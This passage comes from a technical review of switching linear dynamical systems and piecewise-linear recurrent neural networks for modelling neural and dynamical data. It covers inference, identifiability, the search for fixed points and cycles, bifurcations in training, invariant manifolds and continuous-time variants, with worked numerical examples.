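The analyst must infer the rules, the switching weights and both latent sequences from the observations alone. Given the sequence of rules, a plain SLDS is a linear model with Gaussian noise, and one forward and one backward pass through the data give the exact distribution of the continuous states. The recurrent version is more complicated because the active rule also carries information about the position, and the logistic function that links them is not Gaussian. Linderman and colleagues add auxiliary random variables with a Pólya-gamma distribution, which make the link Gaussian once their values are fixed.

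A Gibbs sampler then draws the continuous states, the discrete states, the auxiliary variables and the parameters in turn, each given the current values of the rest. For the oval track, 1,000 rounds were enough. Because the starting point matters, Linderman and colleagues first use principal component analysis to get rough continuous states, fit a simpler switching model to those, and then search for a good order of the rules. Even so, they promise only that the sampler will explore one mode of the distribution.

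### Free rules and shared weights

*Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) rewrites the AL-RNN as a switching affine system. In this form, an AL-RNN is a recurrent SLDS with up to $2^P$ rules, no noise and infinitely steep boundaries. The two models otherwise differ mostly in how their rules relate to each other.

| | Recurrent SLDS | AL-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | $K$, set by the analyst | up to $2^P$, set through $P$ |
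| Matrices | independent | identical except in the columns of ReLU units whose bits differ |
| Next state at a boundary | can jump | continuous |
| Rule, given the state | a probability for each rule | certain |
| Usual fitting method | Bayesian inference | gradient descent |

Giving each rule its own matrix takes many parameters. Eight rules in 20 dimensions need 3,360 numbers for their matrices and offsets. An AL-RNN with 20 units, three of them ReLUs, gets its eight regions from 440. Each SLDS matrix is also fitted only to the time steps that belong to its rule, while the shared weights of an AL-RNN are fitted to all of them. But an SLDS can give a region any linear dynamics without changing the others.

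The analyst has to choose $K$, and a larger $K$ does not always change the latent trajectories much. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) describes recurrent SLDS fits to recordings from human motor cortex with a range of values for $M$ and $K$. With three continuous dimensions and two rules, the latent trajectories closely resembled those of a single linear system.

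Continuity is a strong condition on the rules. Two affine rules agree everywhere on the hyperplane $n^\top z + c = 0$ only if, for some vector $u$,

$$A_1 - A_2 = u\, n^\top \quad \text{and} \quad b_1 - b_2 = u\, c .$$

A PLRNN satisfies the continuity condition automatically, with column $w_j$ of $W$ as $u$. In an SLDS, the difference between two rules has $M^2 + M$ free entries. Continuity would leave only the $M$ entries of $u$ free, so a fitted SLDS will almost never meet the condition by chance.

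Jumps can create behaviour that the modelled system lacks. Suppose one rule subtracts 0.2 from every positive state and the other adds 0.2 to every state that is zero or negative. A state that starts at 0.1 then alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever. A continuous map that pushes states towards zero from both sides must have a fixed point in between, but this map has none. Brenner and colleagues count discontinuity among the weaknesses of switching models, since most applications need a state that changes continuously. The bouncing ball is an exception, because its velocity reverses abruptly at the wall.

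A fitted SLDS gives a probability for each rule at each time step, and on the oval track the rule was uncertain mainly near the switches. In a piecewise-linear network, by contrast, the model's state determines its bitcode exactly, but this is not evidence that the recorded system has the linear regions that the bitcodes label.

Brenner and colleagues argue that inference in switching models is complex and in practice limits these models to systems with few dimensions and fairly simple dynamics. They train the AL-RNN by gradient descent with teacher forcing, which means that every few steps they overwrite some of the latent values with the recorded data so that errors and gradients can't build up. One advantage of Bayesian inference is that it easily handles gaps in the data. When Linderman and colleagues hid 200 time steps of the Lorenz data, their model filled them in, and its estimates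 were more uncertain there.

### Arranging the rules in a tree

Stick-breaking depends on the order of the rules. It needs at least one region that a single hyperplane can separate from all the others, and some partitions have no such region. For example, the regions of a PLRNN with two units are the four quadrants of the plane, and no straight line separates one quadrant from the other three.

*Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (Nassar et al., 2018) replaces the sequence of cuts with a binary tree. Each branching point has a hyperplane and sends the state left or right with a probability that depends on which side of the hyperplane the state is on. Each leaf is a rule. A two-level tree easily makes the four quadrants by cutting along one axis and then cutting each half along the other.

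The tree also links the matrices, because every branching point has its own matrix and the prior distribution of each child's matrix is centred on its parent's, with a smaller variance at deeper levels. Nassar and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to each leaf's matrix being a sum of contributions along the path from the root. The region matrices of an AL-RNN are also such sums, with one level for each ReLU unit, but all branching points on a level share one hyperplane, and switching that level's unit on always adds the same column. The tree prior makes neighbouring rules similar but does not make them give the same result at the boundary.

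An analyst can read the model at any level of its tree. Nassar and colleagues fitted a four-leaf tree to the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable description of the nerve impulse that oscillates indefinitely. The two rules at the middle level reproduced some of the oscillation and then settled at a fixed point, while the four leaf rules reproduced the sustained oscillation. On the Lorenz system, the middle level had one rule for each lobe, and the leaves split each lobe in half.

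### Smoothing the boundaries

Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, go after the jumps themselves. They identify three defects of the recurrent SLDS: it has no built-in smoothness, it tends to oscillate between rules near the boundaries, and the usual fitting methods give no measure of uncertainty about the dynamics. Their model runs in continuous time. Instead of choosing one rule, it blends all of them:

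$$f(z) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(z)\,(A_k z + b_k) ,$$

where $f(z)$ is the velocity at $z$, and the weights $\pi_k(z)$ are positive and sum to 1. Deep inside a region one weight is nearly 1, and the motion is almost exactly linear. Near a boundary the rules mix, over a width that the model learns. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, expresses the uncertainty about $f$ at every point, and this uncertainty grows where there are no data.

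Hu and colleagues simulated 50 neurons driven by a clockwise and an anticlockwise rotation that merge smoothly. Their smooth model recovered the boundary and the fixed points, which the recurrent SLDS located less accurately. When the recurrent SLDS ran freely, it switched rapidly between the two rotations near the boundary. On recordings of 104 neurons in a mouse hypothalamus, both models predicted equally well up to 500 steps ahead, and the smooth model did better beyond that. A Gaussian process with no linear structure did slightly better than both.

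The method's memory use grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions, so it is hard to use with more than three. Unlike a PLRNN, it is also not exactly linear near the boundaries, where a trajectory changes from one rule to another.

### Training a network together with its linear description

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo used the switching idea to analyse recurrent networks instead of recordings. Researchers usually linearise a trained network around its fixed points, but this leaves it unclear which fixed point to use for a given state. The Jacobian SLDS in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* learns to choose a fixed point for each state.

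It consists of a recurrent network $F$ with state $z_t$, and a second system with its own state $a_t$. A small feedforward network $E$ looks at $a_{t-1}$ and proposes an expansion point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$. The second system then moves by the linearisation of $F$ at that point:

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,(s_t - s^*) .$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ with respect to the state, $B$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, and $s^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. The number of rules is not fixed, because $E$ can produce any number of expansion points. The rules have no parameters of their own, because their matrices all come from $F$.

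Training adjusts $F$ and $E$ together to minimise

$$\lambda_1 L_F + \lambda_2 L_a + \lambda_e \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t, s^*) \rVert^2 + \lambda_a \sum_t \lVert a_t - z_t \rVert^2 .$$

$L_F$ and $L_a$ measure how badly the network and its linear partner do the task. The third term pushes the expansion points towards fixed points of $F$, and the fourth keeps the two trajectories close to each other. Smith and colleagues gave the third term the largest weight, 100, compared with 10 or 20 for the fourth and 1 to 3 for the task terms.

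They tried three tasks. In the first, a network of 100 gated units stored three bits, as in Sussillo and Barak's example. In the second, a network of 128 simple units received two noisy inputs and had to add up the one that a context signal indicated. The third used a model of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. In this task, the expansion network learned effectively a single linear system, the same at every moment of every trial, although nothing in the method forced it to.

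For the first two tasks, Smith and colleagues measured the distance between the network's state and its linear approximation, relative to the size of the state. They compared the Jacobian SLDS with ordinary linearisation at the nearest fixed point of a normally trained network, averaging over ten trainings of each. The Jacobian SLDS had a much smaller error on both tasks, even though it ran for whole trials of 25 steps without being reset, while the ordinary linearisation restarted from the network's true state at every step because it would otherwise have diverged.

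However, this comparison is between two different networks, so part of the improvement may come from the co-trained network being easier to linearise. On the three-bit task, it clearly does. The normally trained network had stable fixed points for the eight memories and saddles between them, while the co-trained one had no saddles and used eight fixed points with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. The fixed points changed in the same way when Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of a finished network, so co-training had replaced the mechanism that an analyst might have wanted to explain. On the other two tasks, networks with and without co-training had similar fixed points.

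The method is therefore better suited to building a readable network than to explaining an existing one. To explain an existing network, one could freeze $F$ and train only $E$. A large remaining error would then show that linearisation around fixed points does not describe that network well. The eigenvalues of $J(e_t)$ also leave out part of the motion if $E$ moves the expansion point whenever the state moves. They describe the second system exactly only while $e_t$ is constant, as it nearly was in the monkey model.

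### Do the data determine the rules?

Two analysts could fit the same recording equally well with different rules. A model is identifiable if this cannot happen with unlimited data, apart from harmless differences such as the numbering of the rules. In an SLDS, data alone cannot determine the coordinates of $z$. The observations stay the same if, for any invertible matrix $T$, we replace $z$ by $Tz$, each $A_k$ by $T A_k T^{-1}$ and $C$ by $C T^{-1}$, and adjust the offsets, noise and switching weights to match. This change preserves the eigenvalues of each $A_k$ but can rotate the path of $z$, which is why Linderman and colleagues recovered their oval track in a rotated form.

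Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* that the data determine the latent states up to an affine change of coordinates, for models whose switching does not depend on the state. The 2026 paper by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues extends this result to models with state-dependent switching and allows nonlinear rules. If the noise levels of the rules differ in suitable ways, only the order and scale of the coordinates remain undetermined.

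The theorems assume that the readout is invertible. They also assume that in some part of the state space, each rule is more likely than not to continue, and the rules predict different enough next states for some histories to single out each of them. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues admit that this last condition is hard to interpret and to extend to arbitrary nonlinear dynamics. To identify the switching probabilities as well, they must be analytic (very smooth) functions of the state, which allows the logistic switch of Linderman and colleagues but rules out the hard boundary of a PLRNN. The proofs also rely on Gaussian noise in the latent dynamics, so they do not apply to a deterministic PLRNN.

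Other researchers build identifiability into training. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes DynCL, which learns a set of stable linear matrices by optimizing a contrastive objective instead of reconstructing the data.

Even an identifiable model can be fitted incorrectly when data are limited. Gong, Zhang and Saxena (2026), in *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, simulated spike counts in 128 channels from a plain SLDS with two rules and ten latent dimensions, then fitted the data with a standard SLDS and with their new method. In their example, both fits reconstructed the latent states of new trials equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.82. The standard SLDS picked the right rule with an accuracy of 0.54, barely above chance, and its decay times were off by 44% on average. The new method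 had an accuracy of 0.95 and an average decay-time error of 11%.

Gong and colleagues trace the problem to the likelihood, which depends mainly on the predicted observations and only indirectly on the decay rates behind them. The standard method also uses one shared estimate of the continuous states to update every rule, so when the active rule is uncertain, statistics from one rule affect the fit of another. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each candidate rule and starts from correlations in the data at several time lags. The decay times of slow modes are the most sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalues. With steps of 5 milliseconds, an eigenvalue of 0.98 means a decay time of about 250 milliseconds, and an eigenvalue of 0.99 means about 500.

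## What can be calculated exactly from the region matrices?

Inside a region, a PLRNN follows a single affine rule, $z_t = J z_{t-1} + h$, where $J = A + WD$ is the region matrix and $h$ includes any constant input. This rule can be solved completely with linear algebra, but a solution is valid only if it lies in the region that $J$ belongs to. Finding fixed points and cycles therefore requires solving a linear equation and then checking the signs of the solution.

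### Fixed points, real and virtual

A fixed point satisfies $z^* = J z^* + h$, which is the same as

$$(I - J)\, z^* = h ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of $J$, this equation has exactly one solution. If the signs of its entries match the bitcode of $J$, the solution is a real fixed point of the network, and the eigenvalues of $J$ determine whether it attracts or repels nearby states. If any sign differs, the solution is a virtual fixed point. The network does not stay there, because it applies a different matrix at that state. A virtual fixed point can still explain the motion inside the region: if all eigenvalues of $J$ have absolute values below 1, trajectories approach the virtual point until they leave the region.

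If 1 is an eigenvalue of $J$, the region has either no fixed point or a continuous set of fixed points. The gating network described earlier has a continuous set, because its first unit can hold any value while its second unit is at zero.

The one-unit network has slope 1.5 below zero, slope −1.5 above zero and offset 1. For bit 0, the fixed-point equation is $(1 - 1.5)\,z = 1$, which gives $z = -2$. For bit 1, it is $(1 + 1.5)\,z = 1$, which gives $z = 0.4$. Each solution has the sign its bit requires, so both fixed points are real. Both are unstable because each slope has absolute value 1.5, which is greater than 1.

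### Cycles

Suppose that a $k$-cycle visits regions with matrices $J_1, \dots, J_k$, in that order. Applying the $k$ affine rules one after another amounts to a single affine rule, and the first state of the cycle is a fixed point of that rule:

$$z_1 = (I - J_k \cdots J_1)^{-1} \big(I + J_k + J_k J_{k-1} + \dots + J_k \cdots J_2\big)\, h .$$

Applying the rules in turn gives the other states. The analyst must then check all $k$ states against their bitcodes, and the cycle is virtual if even one sign is wrong.

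For the one-unit network and the bits 10, the two rules are $z_2 = -1.5 z_1 + 1$ and $z_1 = 1.5 z_2 + 1$. Together they give $z_1 = -2.25 z_1 + 2.5$, so $z_1 \approx 0.769$ and $z_2 \approx -0.154$. Both signs match the bits, so the 2-cycle is real. For the bits 110, the three rules combine to $z_1 = 3.375 z_1 + 0.25$, so $z_1 \approx -0.105$. The first bit requires a positive value, so this 3-cycle is virtual.

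| Bits | Solution | Type | Product of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | real | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | real | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.769, −0.154 | real | −2.25 |
| 110 | −0.105, 1.158, −0.737 | virtual | 3.375 |
| 100 | 1.086, −0.629, 0.057 | virtual | −3.375 |

Every other code of up to three bits either starts one of these cycles at a different state or repeats a fixed point. The network therefore has no 3-cycle.

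The eigenvalues of the product $J_k \cdots J_1$ determine whether a cycle is stable. In the one-unit network, every factor has absolute value 1.5, so every cycle is unstable.

With more than one unit, the eigenvalues of the separate region matrices can be misleading. Take two units with $A = 0.5\,I$, an offset of −1 for each, and weights of 2 from each unit to the other. In regions 10 and 01 the matrices are

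$$J_{10} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{01} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The region matrices $J_{01}$ and $J_{10}$ each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so a network that stayed in either region would converge to a fixed point. But this network has a 2-cycle that alternates between $(1.2, -0.4)$ and $(-0.4, 1.2)$, one in each region. The product $J_{01} J_{10}$ has eigenvalues of about 4.49 and 0.014, so the cycle is a saddle, and most small deviations from it more than quadruple with every round.

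### Lyapunov exponents

The same product, taken along a trajectory that need not repeat, measures chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows,

$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \lVert J_T \cdots J_2 J_1 \rVert ,$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of the region that the trajectory is in at step $t$. If $\lambda$ is positive and the trajectory stays within bounds without settling into a cycle, the motion is chaotic. The matrices in this product are exact, but an analyst can only follow a trajectory for a finite time, so the exponent is usually an estimate.

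The one-unit network is an exception. Each step multiplies the gap between two nearby states by 1.5 on either side of zero, so $\lambda = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, and small gaps double about every 1.7 steps. States between −0.5 and 1 stay in that interval and no cycle attracts them, so the network is chaotic.

### Too many regions to try

An AL-RNN with $P$ ReLU units has up to $2^P$ region matrices, and so up to $2^P$ candidate fixed points. A $k$-cycle needs a bitcode for each of its $k$ states, which makes up to $2^{kP}$ candidates. With ten ReLUs, a computer can solve all 1,024 fixed-point equations almost instantly, but there are about $10^{30}$ candidate 10-cycles. Some of these are impossible or redundant, but removing them hardly reduces the total. For example, a cycle with isolated states cannot lie entirely in one region, and every cycle appears $k$ times, once for each starting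 state.

Eisenmann and colleagues introduced a search algorithm in 2023 that tries only a small fraction of the candidates. They call it SCYFI, for "Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points". It looks for fixed points first and then for cycles of increasing length. For each length $k$ it works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ bitcodes at random.
2. Solve the cycle equation for the corresponding region matrices.
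3. If the signs of all $k$ solution states match the bitcodes and the cycle is new, store it.
4. If some signs don't match, replace the bitcodes with those of the solution states and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of unsuccessful rounds, start again from new random bitcodes. After a set number of such restarts without a new cycle, stop.

The important step is the fourth, which uses each virtual solution as the next guess. In the two-unit network above, suppose the search for fixed points starts in region 10. The solution there is $(-2, -10)$, which is virtual because its first entry is negative. Its bitcode is 00, so the search moves to region 00, where the solution is $(-2, -2)$, a real and stable fixed point.

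The search can also keep repeating the same codes until the limit in the fifth step stops it. In the one-unit network, the code 110 gives a virtual cycle with the signs 010, and the code 010 gives another virtual cycle with the signs 110, so the search returns to 110.

### How well does the search work?

Eisenmann and colleagues first tested SCYFI on a two-unit network that has a single boundary and can be solved by hand. Across a fine grid of values for two of the network's parameters, SCYFI found the same zones of stable 2-cycles and 3-cycles as the formulas, including an area where both cycles exist and the starting state determines which one the network reaches.

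They then measured how many region combinations SCYFI tried before it found a $k$-cycle. In networks with two units, the median number grew linearly with $k$, whereas an exhaustive search would need exponentially more. To test larger networks, they built each one around a known fixed point and counted the attempts needed to find it. How this count grew with the number of units depended on the eigenvalues, but in the cases they considered reasonable, the growth was polynomial or even slower than linear.

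These tests measure how soon the search finds something. They are little help in judging how much it misses, because nobody has a complete list for a large network to compare with. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that the search almost surely succeeds with enough random restarts, but the number needed can be very large. In a 20-unit network, it takes about 3.1 million random draws to have a 95% chance of starting at least once in one particular region. That is three times the number of regions, so random restarts are no better than trying every region when success must be guaranteed.

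SCYFI provably needs at most linear time under certain conditions, which include $\lVert A \rVert + \lVert W \rVert < 1$. This inequality means that every step of the network brings any two states closer together, so the network has one fixed point and no cycles, and running it from any state leads to the fixed point. The theorem therefore covers the networks that need the search least, and SCYFI's good performance on other networks remains unexplained. An analyst can verify any cycle SCYFI reports by substitution, but a cycle may still exist when it reports none.

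### A complete search for low-rank networks

For some networks, a complete search for fixed points is feasible. The fixed points of a low-rank network all lie in its $R$-dimensional subspace, which crosses comparatively few regions, and Pals and colleagues use this to limit the search. With $N$ ReLU units, a naive search would solve $2^N$ systems of $N$ equations. Searching only the subspace reduces this to the order of $N^R$ systems of $R$ equations. For 100 units and $R = 2$, the earlier limit of 5,051 regions means that solving at most 5,051 pairs of equations finds every fixed point.

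Pals and colleagues applied this to a rank-2 network that had to remember an angle after a brief input. They fitted a second network to the first one's noisy activity and calculated all of the second network's fixed points. These showed that the second network had recovered the first one's approximate ring attractor, a closed curve along which the state hardly moves.

Unlike SCYFI, this method guarantees that the list is complete, but the number of systems to solve depends strongly on rank. For 100 units and $R = 10$, it is at most about $2 \times 10^{13}$. The guarantee covers only fixed points. An exhaustive search for $k$-cycles would have to consider sequences of regions, whose number can reach the $k$-th power of the number of regions.

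### When a cycle meets a boundary

The results so far hold for fixed weights. When the weights change, as they do in training, fixed points and cycles move. They can also appear, disappear or change stability, and such a qualitative change is called a bifurcation. In a border-collision bifurcation, which occurs in piecewise-linear maps but not in smooth ones, a fixed point or a state of a cycle reaches a switching boundary. The fixed point or cycle may then change stability, or it may meet another fixed point or cycle and vanish together with it.

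The virtual 3-cycles in the table show how this happens. Let the slopes of the one-unit network be $s$ and $-s$ instead of 1.5 and −1.5. The first state of the candidate 110 is then

$$z_1 = \frac{1 + s - s^2}{1 - s^3} .$$

It is negative at $s = 1.5$, reaches the boundary at $s = (1 + \sqrt{5})/2 \approx 1.618$ and is positive for larger $s$. The last state of the candidate 100 reaches the boundary from the other side at the same value of $s$. The two candidates are the same cycle there, and for larger $s$ they are two separate, real 3-cycles. This can happen without any eigenvalue passing through 1 or −1.

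Other bifurcations do depend on the eigenvalues. Suppose a single unit has slope $a$ and offset 1 in the region above zero, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Its stable fixed point is $1/(1-a)$, which is 10 for $a = 0.9$ and 100 for $a = 0.99$. As $a$ approaches 1, the fixed point goes to infinity, and for $a > 1$ it is virtual. This is a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$, which rises from 100 at $a = 0.9$ to 10,000 at $a = 0.99$.

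A training algorithm follows these derivatives, so it has difficulty near this point. Eisenmann and colleagues prove in general that the gradient of the loss becomes infinite at a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, for every starting state in the basin of the fixed point or cycle that bifurcates. Slow modes have eigenvalues close to 1, so a network that learns to store information may well come close to such a bifurcation during training.

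They also state that the gradient vanishes at a border-collision bifurcation, but this cannot be true for all parameters. The fixed point of a single unit, $h/(1-a)$, reaches the boundary when $h = 0$. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to $a$ is then zero, consistent with the theorem, but the derivative with respect to $h$ is $1/(1-a)$, which is nonzero.

### Jumps in the training loss

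The loss of a recurrent network often falls smoothly for a while and then suddenly jumps. Researchers have suspected since the early 1990s that bifurcations cause some of these jumps. They can use SCYFI to look for these bifurcations by listing the network's fixed points and cycles after each training step and noting when one appears, disappears or changes stability.

Eisenmann and colleagues trained only two parameters of a PLRNN to reproduce a 16-cycle, so that they could map the loss over the whole parameter plane. The cliffs in the loss coincided with the bifurcation curves that SCYFI found, and the loss jumped when training crossed one of these curves.

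They then trained a shallow PLRNN with six latent dimensions and 20 hidden ReLUs on the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. Once well trained, the network had a stable 39-cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spikes. The loss had jumped several times during training. Around one of the largest jumps, SCYFI detected a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, after which the network's state diverged towards minus infinity and the network lost the spiking it had learned.

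This is convincing for the jumps they examined, but they do not report what share of all jumps coincides with a bifurcation. The method can also report a bifurcation where there is none, because SCYFI may miss a cycle after one training step and find it after the next.

One remedy is generalized teacher forcing, a training method from Hess and colleagues. It replaces each latent state during training with a weighted average of the network's own prediction and a state inferred from the data. If the inferred state has weight $\alpha$, every Jacobian in the gradient is multiplied by $1 - \alpha$. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that this rules out degenerate transcritical bifurcations during training if $r = \lVert A \rVert + \lVert W \rVert > 1$ and $\alpha > 1 - 1/r$. For $r = 2$, the condition is $\alpha > 1/2$. In their example, a ten-unit network learned a cycle smoothly with $\alpha = 0.1$,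 but without forcing its loss jumped sharply several times. The proof applies to the network during forcing. When the same network runs freely, $\alpha$ is zero and its eigenvalues are no longer scaled down.

### Basin boundaries

A list of attractors does not include their basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each attractor. In the one-unit network, all states between −2 and 2 end up in the chaotic interval. States below −2 go to minus infinity, and so do states above 2, because they land below −2 after one step. The state 2 itself lands on the unstable fixed point −2, and no other state leads there, so these two points form the boundary of the chaotic interval's basin.

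In higher dimensions, saddles usually play this role. A saddle's stable manifold is the set of states that converge to it, and its unstable manifold is the set of states that converge to it when time runs backwards. Trajectories that start on opposite sides of a stable manifold can behave very differently in the long run. The 2-cycle of the two-unit network is a saddle of this kind. From $(1.1, -0.4)$ the network settles at $(-2, -2)$, but from $(1.3, -0.4)$ its state grows without limit.

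In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann and colleagues construct stable and unstable manifolds region by region. They first use SCYFI to locate a saddle. In the saddle's own region, the stable manifold is the flat set through the saddle along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute values below 1. Their method picks random points on this piece, runs the network backwards from them until they enter other regions, and fits a new piece to the points in each region. It repeats this until it reaches no new regions or hits a set limit. The method constructs unstable manifolds the same way, but uses the remaining eigenvectors and runs the network forwards.

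Running a PLRNN backwards is tricky because the matrix to invert depends on the unknown previous state. The algorithm first solves for the previous state using the current state's region, then checks the answer with a forward step. If the check fails, it tries the region containing the calculated state, then regions it used before, and finally bitcodes with one or more bits flipped.

The main version of the method assumes that every state has exactly one predecessor. This holds if the determinants of neighbouring region matrices have the same sign. The one-unit network doesn't meet this condition because its slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, so its basin boundary is two separate points instead of one connected piece. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for models of natural systems, since differential equations normally determine a system's past as well as its future.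 They encourage invertibility by penalising negative determinants in training. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions, chosen along the network's trajectories, was enough to make nearly the whole map invertible.

The manifold cannot always be calculated as exactly as a fixed point. Each step of the network turns flat pieces into flat pieces, but where the motion spirals, a region can contain so many short pieces that they resemble a curved surface. The algorithm approximates such surfaces with kernel principal component analysis, a statistical method for curved data.

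Eisenmann and colleagues score a calculated manifold by how close its points come to the saddle, compared with random points nearby, where 1 is a perfect score. For a network trained on the Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system with two attractors, the score was 0.97, and the boundary agreed with the flow of the true system. The score was 0.95 for an AL-RNN with 15 units, six of them ReLUs, on a simulated choice between two options. Its two stable fixed points were almost equally far from the boundary (0.34 and 0.32), so the model had no strong preference for either choice.

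For a model of the Lorenz system, the score was only 0.78. The manifolds of the model's saddle still agreed well with those of the original equations, even though the training data came only from the chaotic attractor.

An AL-RNN with 25 units, fitted to voltage recordings from a cortical neuron, had a stable 38-cycle for the spiking, a stable fixed point for rest, and a saddle whose stable manifold separated the two. The resting state was 1.2 from this boundary, while the spiking cycle came no closer than 2.3 at its lowest point, so a smaller push can start the spiking than can stop it at that point. An experimenter could test this prediction, but it depends on a boundary with a score of 0.76, the lowest of the examples.

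### Manifolds and chaos

Stable and unstable manifolds can also be used to prove that a network has chaotic motion. If the two manifolds of one saddle cross at a point away from the saddle, the trajectory through that point approaches the saddle both forwards and backwards in time. Every other state on this trajectory is also a crossing, so the manifolds fold back and forth endlessly. By the Smale–Birkhoff theorem, the network then has a set of states with chaotic dynamics.

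Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-dimensional piecewise-linear map, and a separate calculation by formula agreed with their result. The map's Lyapunov exponents stayed the same over the range of offsets for which the chaotic attractor exists. A crossing does not by itself show that trajectories settle on the chaotic set, since they may only pass by it. The Lyapunov exponent of a long trajectory shows whether they settle there.

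In a model trained on human electrocardiograms, they found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles and concluded that the heart signal is chaotic. The crossing does not justify that conclusion, because a crossing from one saddle to another does not in general produce chaos unless further crossings lead back to the first. Even a complete proof would apply only to the fitted model, which could be chaotic when the heart is not.

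The method also cannot trace the manifold of a saddle that the earlier SCYFI search missed. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows with the number of regions, $2^P$. In chaotic systems the manifolds can fold into fractals, which no finite number of fitted pieces can represent.

### Piecewise-linear networks in continuous time

A discrete-time network can represent an oscillation as a $k$-cycle only if the oscillation repeats exactly after a whole number of steps. Otherwise its states gradually fill a closed curve, and SCYFI has no cycle to find. Discrete time is also awkward for data with irregular gaps between measurements. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, address both problems by using the AL-RNN's formula for the velocity of the state instead of the next state:

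$$\frac{dz}{dt} = A z + W \Phi^*(z) + h .$$

The regions are the same as before. Inside a region with an invertible matrix $J$, the solution that starts from $z_0$ is

$$z(t) = e^{Jt}\big(z_0 + J^{-1} h\big) - J^{-1} h .$$

This gives the state at any time without computing it in small time steps. A region has an equilibrium, the continuous-time version of a fixed point, at $-J^{-1} h$ if that point lies in the region. SCYFI can search for equilibria by using this formula instead of the discrete-time formula. An equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of $J$ have negative real parts.

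The solution is valid only until the trajectory crosses a boundary, and the crossing time generally has no formula. Each coordinate of $z(t)$ is a constant plus a sum of exponentials, some of which may oscillate, and the network switches when one of its ReLU coordinates first crosses zero. Looking for a change of sign between two times is not enough. For example,

$$1 - 3e^{-t} + 3e^{-3t}$$

is 1 at the start and close to 1 for large $t$, but it is negative between about $t = 0.30$ and $t = 0.93$. A method that compared only the two ends would miss both crossings. Brändle and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which calculates bounds on a function over a whole stretch of time. If the bounds exclude zero, the algorithm discards that stretch. Otherwise it narrows or splits the stretch and examines the earliest part first. To train the network, they also need to know how the crossing time changes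 with the weights, which follows from a formula for implicit functions, except when the trajectory only touches the boundary.

Periodic orbits are harder to calculate in continuous time than in discrete time. An orbit that crosses $r$ boundaries has $r$ unknown travel times, and its starting point on the first boundary has $M - 1$ unknown coordinates. The $M - 1 + r$ equations for these unknowns contain exponentials, so the analyst needs a numerical solver and a first guess at the sequence of regions. The equations are exact, but the orbit's calculated location, which Brändle and colleagues call exact, is only as accurate as the solver.

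The continuous PLRNN was compared with the discrete version and with Neural ODEs, in which a neural network gives the velocity and a general-purpose solver calculates the trajectory. On the Lorenz system, the median mismatch between the true and reconstructed attractors was 0.37 for the continuous PLRNN, 0.30 for the best Neural ODE and 0.24 for the discrete PLRNN. The continuous PLRNN's result differed significantly only from that of the discrete PLRNN. With ten ReLUs, training took 33 seconds for the continuous PLRNN, 107 for that Neural ODE and less than 5 for the discrete PLRNN. So for evenly spaced data, the discrete network is the better choice unless the analyst needs the state between time steps.

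The ranking reverses on irregular data, where the continuous network does better. Brändle and colleagues simulated a simple spiking neuron and kept a random 10% of the measurements. The discrete network, which relied on interpolated values, had a mismatch of 15.3, compared with 6.6 for the continuous one. Neural ODEs scored between 6.2 and 7.5, so the gain comes from continuous time rather than the linear regions. The regions make training faster and the model easier to analyse. In the fitted network, for instance, the boundary crossings lined up well with the neuron's spikes.

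On recordings from a cortical neuron, the continuous and discrete PLRNNs did about equally well, and both did better than the Neural ODEs. The continuous network again had both a stable equilibrium and a periodic orbit for the spiking, so the coexistence of rest and spiking in the discrete model is probably not a by-product of its time steps. Training occasionally failed when the eigenvectors of a region matrix were nearly parallel, which makes the formula for $z(t)$ numerically unreliable.

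## What does the sequence of bitcodes reveal?

Fixed points, cycles and manifolds describe a network's motion in detail. A coarser description records only the bitcode of the state's region at each step. For example, the one-unit network with slopes 1.5 and −1.5 and offset 1, started at $z = 1$, produces the sequence 1011110111…. Moving the network forward one step deletes the first bit of the sequence. Symbolic dynamics, a branch of mathematics that goes back to the 1890s, studies such sequences, and its basic question is which ones a system can produce.

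### Drawing the transition graph

In the transition graphs of Brenner and colleagues, each node is a region, and an arrow runs from region A to region B if some state on the attractor moves from A to B in one step. The attractor of the one-unit network is the interval from −0.5 to 1. A negative state on it always leads to a value of at least 0.25, so a 0 is always followed by a 1. A positive state can lead to either region. The graph therefore has arrows from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, and from 1 to itself.

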